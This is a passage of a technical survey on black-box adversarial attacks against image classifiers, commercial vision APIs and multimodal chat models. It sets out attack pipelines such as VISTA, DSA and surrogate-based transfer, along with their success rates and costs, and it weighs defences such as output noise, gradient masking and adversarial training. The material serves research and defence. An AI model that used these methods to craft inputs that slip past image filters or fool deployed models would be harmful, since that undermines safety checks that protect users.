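These averages count every failure as 1,000 queries. Successful attacks alone took between 9 and 79 queries on average, depending on the service and norm. DSA therefore tended to succeed early or not at all, as one would expect if most successes were ordinary transfers that needed a few tries. The sample is small, however, so 18 successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 70% to 97%.

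Shen and colleagues also ran the same attacks in the laboratory, which shows how far each attack's success rate fell on commercial services. The table gives the range of success rates across four victim models or services under the ℓ2 limit. HybridAttack starts a query attack from a transferred picture, and ODS uses surrogates to choose search directions.

| Attack | Laboratory, same training data | Laboratory, different training data | Commercial services |
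|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 99.1–99.9% | 96.1–99.2% | 90–100% |
| HybridAttack | 85.2–96.5% | 89.9–96.1% | 45–65% |
| Boundary Attack with ODS | 94.9–98.9% | 86.0–98.0% | 10–60% |

Training the surrogates on different photographs made little difference, but the two older attacks did much worse against commercial services. This is partly because the query budget fell from 4,000 in the laboratory to 1,000. Boundary Attack with ODS averaged between 799 and 1,957 queries in the laboratory, so a cap of 1,000 would have stopped many runs that later succeeded. DSA declined less, partly because it rarely needed 1,000 queries.

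In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested their attack on Google Cloud Vision and AWS Rekognition but report no success rates. The attack uses a surrogate to rank pixels by importance, then tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering red, green and blue at each pixel. It keeps the best combination if it weakens the correct class. At eight queries per pixel, the cap of 400 queries allowed at most 50 changed pixels, or less than 0.1% of the picture. Each pixel could change by any amount.

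The published examples show the score of the correct class falling, sometimes to zero, but not how often the attack would make the service give a wrong answer. In the laboratory, the same version fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of photographs but averaged 980 queries. When each pixel value could change by at most 4/255, it succeeded on 60% within 20,000 queries.

### Chat models that accept pictures

A multimodal chat model answers questions about a picture in free text, so the attacker gets neither a fixed list of classes nor a score. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) attacked three such models: GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared direct access to the victim with a free substitute, keeping the rest of the attack the same.

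The attacker has a source photograph, for example of a pizza, and wants the model to describe the contents of a target photograph, for example elephants. The attack, called VISTA, has three stages:

1. The attacker covers a small square of the source photograph with grey and asks a chat model about the result. One prompt asks for a neutral description, one asks about the target's contents, and one misleadingly suggests that they are present. The attacker repeats this for 40 squares and maps where covering the picture changes the answers most.
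2. The attacker runs a gradient attack on eight surrogate encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers. The attack makes the encoding of the source photograph resemble that of the target. The map determines where the largest changes go, within an overall limit of 16/255.
3. The attacker submits the finished picture to the victim and asks for a description.

The first stage takes 121 queries, three for each square and one for the uncovered photograph. The attacker sends them either to the victim or to Qwen3-VL, an open model running on the attacker's own computer. In the second case, the victim receives nothing before the final picture. Querying the victim makes VISTA a hybrid attack, although the victim's answers affect only the map and the weights of the surrogates and never show whether an altered picture works.

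The next table gives the success rates on 100 pairs of photographs. M-Attack and FOA-Attack are transfer attacks that use several surrogate models and no queries to the target. Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* and reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

| Attack | Queries to the victim | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
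|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA, probing the victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| VISTA, probing a local model | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| AttackVLM, with queries | 121 | 1% | 1% | 0% |

### What the paid queries bought

VISTA's success rate was four to six percentage points higher when it probed the victim directly. The 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlap on all three models. On Claude, they run from 60.4% to 78.1% with direct access and from 54.2% to 72.7% without. Across the three models, VISTA succeeded in 252 of 300 attempts with direct access, compared with 238 without it. If all the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The success rate was higher with direct access on every model, so direct access may help a little, but the experiment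 is too small to establish this.

Other choices mattered more. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied the weight of each kind of answer in the map, the local version's success on Claude ranged from 53% to 68%. With only 61 queries, the direct version succeeded 90%, 79% and 59% of the time on the three models, slightly below the local version on each. Increasing the number of queries from 121 to 361 changed the results by no more than two points.

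On Claude, VISTA succeeded 19% of the time without a map, 64% with a map from the local model, and 70% with a map from Claude's own answers. Most of what the attacker needed to learn about Claude was therefore available from a different model. On GPT-5 and Gemini, the map could add little because the transfer attacks without probing already did about as well as VISTA.

The 121 queries cost about $0.15 per picture on GPT-5 and $0.21 on the other two models. If the measured differences are accurate, an attacker would pay between $3.55 and $5.17 for each additional success. An attacker who can use any misclassified picture would do better to craft another one with the local version. Paying is easier to justify if the attacker needs one particular picture to work and can submit it only once, but even then the benefit is uncertain.

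AttackVLM, the baseline with the same number of queries as VISTA, starts from a transferred picture and uses the victim's answers to estimate a gradient. It succeeded on 0% to 2% of pictures with 61, 121 or 241 queries. The low rate is unsurprising because even an estimate from 121 exact slopes would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.028 with the true gradient of a 224 by 224 colour picture. The comparison also matches only the number of queries. AttackVLM used one surrogate encoder while VISTA used eight, and AttackVLM's transferred pictures rarely worked even before the queries began.

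A stronger baseline would use the same queries to submit finished pictures from the local version, each made with different settings. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't test this. Computing time would limit the number of tries, since each picture took 6.35 minutes to make locally. Three tries would take about 19 minutes, and 121 would take almost 13 hours.

The high success rates depend on a large perturbation limit. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reduced it from 16/255 to 8/255, the direct version's success rate fell to 82% on GPT-5, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

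JPEG compression made little difference at the full limit. On 50 pictures, VISTA succeeded against GPT-5 94% of the time without compression and 90% to 96% at three quality levels. The researchers also uploaded 100 pictures from the local version to the chat models' ordinary websites, where 92% succeeded. This is higher than the local version's 79% average in the main test, so the selected pictures may have been easier than a random sample.

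### What counts as success

The tests of BASES and DPAttack on Google Cloud Vision, like the one in *StyLess*, counted any change of the top label as a success. Such a change may do no harm, because the service returns several labels and the others can still describe the picture correctly. For example, a website that blocks every picture with "weapon" anywhere in its labels would still block one if "weapon" dropped from first place to third.

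If two labels have nearly equal scores, even saving the file again might swap their order. Researchers could check for this by compressing the original photographs, or adding random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation, and reporting how often the top label changes.

Some tests set a stricter standard. In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020), an attack on the labelling service Imagga aimed to remove all three original top labels from the list. The main categories used in the DSA tests are also more informative than a top label, because a top label might change only to a near-synonym.

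Targeted attacks can also be judged by loose standards. The 342 successes on Google Cloud Vision include every picture for which the target, or a class with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere among ten labels. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) uses the same kind of rule and reports 61% success for the target "bulldog", but 24% for "grey owl". The label "dog" counted as a success for "bulldog". More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so some photographs may have met this standard before the attack, unless the researchers excluded them.

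With chat models, the success rate depends on how closely the answer has to match the target. In the VISTA tests, a language model scored the similarity between the victim's descriptions of the altered picture and the target photograph from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counted as a success, and human judges mostly agreed with these decisions. At a threshold of 0.8, the direct version's success rate fell from 97% to 28% on GPT-5, from 85% to 29% on Gemini and from 70% to 7% on Claude. The altered picture usually made the model describe something related to the target, but much less often the same scene.

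The harm also depends on how the customer uses the service's answer. A lower score for the correct class, as in the GreedyPixel examples, may not matter to someone sorting holiday photographs. But it could get a forbidden picture past a filter that blocks only above a certain score, even if the top label stays the same. A more useful measure for such a filter would be the share of forbidden pictures that get through and are still recognizable to people as forbidden.

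## Why a defence can stop one route and not the other

A direct attacker relies on the victim model's answers to slightly altered copies of a picture, while a transfer attacker relies on the surrogate's gradient being roughly right for the victim too. If the owner makes the answers less informative, this hinders the direct attacker, but an adversarial example already made on a surrogate works as well as before. Stateful detection also fails to stop a transfer attacker whose only query is the finished picture. To stop both routes, the owner has to change which pictures the model gets wrong.

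### Hiding or rounding the scores

If the owner returns only labels, attackers can't use score-based attacks and have to switch to label-only ones. This slows untargeted attacks but doesn't prevent them. On ResNet-50, the label-only attack RayS needed about seven times as many queries as the score-based Square Attack. Rounding the scores is a milder version of the same defence, and mainly hinders attacks that measure very small changes in them.

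Djilani and colleagues describe a defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which alters the model's scores to mislead score-based attacks while preserving the model's accuracy. An image that already fools the model should usually still fool it, because the defence is designed to leave most labels unchanged.

These defences do not affect an attacker who downloads a surrogate, but they do hinder extraction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that limiting the information in each answer weakens attacks that simply train on the answers. For example, Shi and colleagues' untargeted transfer rate was 28 points lower when they trained on labels instead of scores.

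But an attacker can extract a model using only the labels it returns. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) introduced a label-only method, DFMS-HL, that outperformed an earlier method while using 1/500 as many queries. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, give the earlier method's query count as 4 billion, so DFMS-HL needed about 8 million.

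### Adding randomness

Many direct attacks compare two scores that differ very little, and a small amount of noise can hide the difference. Suppose the owner adds noise with standard deviation s to every score, and the attacker measures a slope by moving one pixel value up and down by h. The noise in the two scores gives the slope a typical error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{2h} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}\,h}$$

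*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) found that noise with a variance of one millionth (s = 0.001) can prevent finite difference attacks without affecting accuracy. With ZOO's step of h = 0.0001, this noise would cause an error of about 7 in the estimated slope. A true slope of 7 would take the score from 0 to 1 when one pixel value moved by a seventh of its range, and real slopes are far smaller.

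The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, but reducing the error to a hundredth of its size takes 10,000 times as many queries. Taking larger steps helps more, so noise of 0.001 should interfere with Square Attack only when a square barely changes the score.

The owner can also add noise to the picture before classifying it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested this against eight direct attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that it neutralized most of them with almost no loss of accuracy. It can disrupt NES, for example, because the noise NES adds and subtracts has a standard deviation of only 0.001. If the owner adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each query and the loss is roughly linear, the owner's noise affects the comparison about seven times as much as the attacker's.

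*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) also fine-tunes the model on noisy pictures, which gives a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It doesn't test attacks that use a surrogate, but noise would probably do little against them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the adversarial direction shifts the output by εmn. Random noise with standard deviation τ shifts it by only about τm√n, if the weights are similar in size. For a 224 by 224 colour picture with ε = 8/255 and τ = 0.01, the adversarial shift is about 1,200 times as large as the shift from noise. If the surrogate gets only 60% of the weights' signs right, the adversarial shift is still about 240 times as large.

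*Output Randomization* (2021) tested transfer attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise on its outputs. The attacker knew the network's architecture and had its training data. Examples crafted on a surrogate trained without noise were very successful, but success fell sharply when the attacker also trained the surrogate with noise. Against this defence, then, a surrogate works less well when it imitates the victim more closely. The paper recommends combining the noise with adversarial training.

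### Hiding the gradient

*Gradient masking* makes the victim's gradient useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary much. For example, the loss may be almost flat around each training image and rise steeply further away. An attacker who follows the victim's gradient then fails to find adversarial examples, even though they are close by.

The researchers who copied MetaMind's digit classifier in 2016 argued that a surrogate avoids this problem. The attacker trains it on the victim's labels in the ordinary way, so its loss isn't flat in the same places. They tested this on *defensive distillation*, in which the owner trains a second network on the softened scores of a first one, flattening the loss near the training pictures. A one-step attack using the distilled network's own gradient failed, but examples crafted on a surrogate fooled it.

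Their tests of adversarial training, in which the owner trains the model on adversarial examples, support the same conclusion. They trained a digit classifier on examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. Examples crafted with the victim's own gradient fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples crafted on the copy fooled it 38.54% of the time. The attacker did better without access to the victim's parameters, so the training must have hidden some weaknesses without removing them. But training at ε = 0.3 stopped both attacks almost completely.

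Gradient masking can also stop a direct attacker who estimates the gradient from tiny changes in the scores, because there is almost no slope to measure. It should be less effective against Square Attack, which makes large changes, and against label-only attacks, which work at the decision boundary and don't need the gradient where the scores are flat.

### Does a copy inherit the defence?

A surrogate trained on the target model's labels learns where those labels change. This training does not push it to reproduce a flat loss between the target's decision boundaries, but it can reproduce a boundary that adversarial training has moved. Reproducing that boundary may or may not help the attacker.

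Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, used classifiers' scores to extract copies of them, and found that adversarially trained classifiers were easier to copy than ordinary ones. With 15,000 queries, the copy of an ordinary house-number classifier was 57.17% accurate, and the best copy of an adversarially trained one was 65.39% accurate. Copies of adversarially trained models also resisted adversarial examples better, but Khaled and colleagues suggest in their discussion that they crafted those examples on the victim models. If so, the copies may have resisted them partly because the examples didn't transfer.

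Yuan and colleagues give better evidence. Their victim was a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained a surrogate to copy it from labels alone, using artificial pictures whose class the surrogate was unsure of, since these tend to lie near a decision boundary. They tested both models with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, most of which use the model's own gradients. With a limit of 8/255, the victim still classified 47.91% of pictures correctly and the surrogate 39.51%, so the surrogate had inherited most of the defence.

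This made it a much better surrogate. The table shows how often untargeted examples with the same limit fooled the victim, depending on which model the attacker used to craft them.

| Model used to craft the examples | Success against the victim |
|---|---|
| Copy made with DFME | 9.06% |
| Copy made with DFMS-HL | 14.52% |
| Yuan and colleagues' copy | 24.59% |
| Network adversarially trained on the real data | 24.33% |
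| The victim itself | 31.25% |

Attacks using the copy achieved almost four fifths of what an attacker with full access to the victim could. But making the copy took 38.4 million queries, which would cost about $41,000 at Google's price for label detection. An attacker who can download a suitable adversarially trained network gets about the same result for free.

In the extreme case, the attacker reproduces the victim's function. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* reports a copy that matched the victim apart from tiny rounding errors, and adversarial examples made on the copy transferred to the victim 100% of the time.

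### Opposite effects of the learning rate

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, has opposite effects on robustness to the two routes. Lowering it made models more robust to transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points, while raising it made them more robust to query attacks by up to 28 points.

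Their explanation is based on smoothness, meaning how slowly the loss gradient changes as the image changes. They measure this by the curvature σ, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is higher when the gradient changes faster. They confirmed on CIFAR-10 that training at a low learning rate tends to produce models with higher curvature.

For query attacks, they use an earlier result about how large a change δ has to be. If g is the gradient and c is the amount by which the loss must rise, then

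$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 10, a curvature of 10 guarantees that no change shorter than 0.08 fools the model. At a curvature of 40, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than 0.02. A less smooth model may therefore have adversarial examples closer to the original picture, where a query attack can find them sooner.

Transfer depends on two models. The attacker's surrogates are typically smooth, so their gradients are a poor guide to a victim whose gradient turns quickly. Zimmer and Karame derive an upper limit on the probability of transfer, made up of one term for each model. The victim's term is

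$$\frac{\xi}{\ell - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ is the victim's average loss, ℓ is its lowest loss for any wrong label, B is the greatest length of its gradient, and S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. A lower S reduces the limit, as their account requires. But a higher σ makes the denominator smaller and raises the limit, so the formula supports their account only if S falls enough to outweigh this. That is plausible, because the median cosine they measured between the victim's gradient and a surrogate's fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero as they lowered the learning rate.

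Most of the experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 1,000 test images. The transfer attack, Common Weakness, crafted its examples on ten surrogates with various architectures. The query attack was Square Attack with at most 500 queries. The largest improvement against each attack came from a group of three networks that were trained on separate parts of the data and had their outputs averaged. Lowering the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.001 raised the share of images that survived the transfer attack from 2% to 66%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased survival under the query attack from 20% to 48%.

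The 28-point gain gives an owner with default settings no new protection, because the default learning rate was already 0.1 and raising it further didn't help these groups. Lowering the rate to stop transfer attacks would remove part of the protection the owner already has. On ImageNet, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised survival under transfer attacks only from 11% to 20%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

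It's also unclear how much of the protection against transfer would last. Zimmer and Karame trained all ten surrogates with default settings, so none of them resembled a victim trained at a low learning rate. An attacker who also trained surrogates at a low learning rate might do better.

### What a test of one route misses

The next table uses Zimmer and Karame's results for single networks on CIFAR-10. The share of pictures that survive both attacks can't be larger than the share that survive either one, so the last column gives the smaller of the two preceding shares as an upper limit. "Tuned" is the best result of a search over learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size.

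| Victim model | Correct, no attack | Survive transfer | Survive 500 queries | Survive both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 13% |
| Tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% | 30% |
| Adversarially trained | 86% | 69% | 68% | 68% |

An owner who tests only transfer would choose the lowest of the three learning rates, 0.0001, because 48% of pictures survive. At that rate, only 13% survive an attacker with 500 queries. Lowering the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises survival under transfer by 17 points but makes the model weaker against an attacker who can choose either route. An owner who tests only Square Attack would choose a rate of 0.1, which gives no protection against transfer.

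The query column also depends on the 500-query cap. Square Attack could only do better with more queries, so even 30% is an optimistic figure for the tuned model against an attacker who exceeds the cap.

The search shows that tuning can improve both kinds of robustness at once, but not equally. Compared with the average of the settings tried earlier, the tuned single network gained 43 points against transfer and two against queries, but lost five points of ordinary accuracy. Groups of networks trained on separate data did better. Against the best group of five, transfer attacks failed on 62% of pictures and Square Attack failed on 44%, and the group's ordinary accuracy was 87%. Adversarial training was still better against both attacks, by 21 points on average across the setups, but it takes up to 40 GPU hours per model, according to Zimmer and Karame.

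### Adversarial training against both routes

Adversarial training can work against both routes because it changes the model's answers to the altered pictures themselves. *RobustBlack*, the later version of the study by Djilani and colleagues, tests 13 attacks on ImageNet photographs, at a limit of 4/255 unless stated otherwise. The table gives untargeted success rates for four of these attacks, with ordinary networks as surrogates. Swin-L is the hardened transformer from the earlier tests of BASES.

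| Attack | Route | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Hardened Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Transfer | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| TREMBA | Hybrid | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | Hybrid | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| Square Attack | Direct | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |

All four attacks became much weaker against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but Square Attack kept about a fifth of its success, while LGV kept about a thirtieth. The victim had fewer weaknesses for any of them to exploit. Unlike Square Attack, the surrogate-based attacks also lost effectiveness because their surrogates no longer helped find the weaknesses that remained.

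Running LGV for five times as many steps on the same surrogates hardly helped. At the looser limit of 16/255, its success rate against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 rose from 15.16% to 16.39%.

A high ranking against AutoAttack can give false confidence in a defence. One defence that combines a hardened network with an ordinary one ranked second among the tested models against AutoAttack, yet several surrogate-based attacks succeeded more often against it than against older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that this happens because the defence's ordinary network resembles the attacker's ordinary surrogates.

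### Surrogates with the same defence

When Djilani and colleagues crafted the examples on hardened surrogates instead, success against hardened victims rose by about 6.4 percentage points on average. Against Swin-L, the success rate of a transfer attack called GHOST rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. BASES reached 12.55% with these surrogates, compared with 8.65% for Square Attack, so the direct route's lead in the table depends on the attacker using surrogates that aren't hardened. No black-box attack came close to AutoAttack, which succeeded 25.98% of the time against the same model.

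Hardened surrogates reduced attack success against the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 points on average. *Defense That Attacks* found the opposite in tests with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Examples from adversarially trained surrogates reduced the accuracy of ordinary victims to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for examples from ordinary surrogates. The gap was much larger against adversarially trained victims, whose accuracy fell to 13.16% with adversarially trained surrogates and 48.09% with ordinary ones.

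The results probably differ because the surrogates were hardened to different degrees. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models on changes of at most 2/255, while Djilani and colleagues chose very robust ones. A mildly hardened network may rely more on features that many models share, such as the shape of an animal's body, and still have enough in common with ordinary networks for attacks to transfer. The looser attack limit may also have helped the attacks succeed.

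The largest comparison supports matching the surrogate to the victim. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tests nine transfer attacks across 181 models. The table shows the average increase in the victims' error rates, in percentage points. The defended surrogate is the one with medium robustness.

| Victims | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate |
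|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.43 | 20.85 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.54 | 9.00 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.21 | 8.16 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.70 | 4.22 |

On defended CIFAR-10 models, the strongest attack added 4.61 points with undefended surrogates and 17.19 with a defended one. An owner who tested only with undefended surrogates would have underestimated the damage by a factor of 3.7. The defended surrogate's level of robustness made little difference, so an attacker doesn't need the most robust one available.

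Keeping the defence secret would make it harder for the attacker to choose a surrogate, but Fenaux and colleagues found that secrecy helped only slightly. They modelled the choice of surrogate and victim as a game. The victim's error rate was at most 1.04 points higher when the attacker knew whether the victim was defended.
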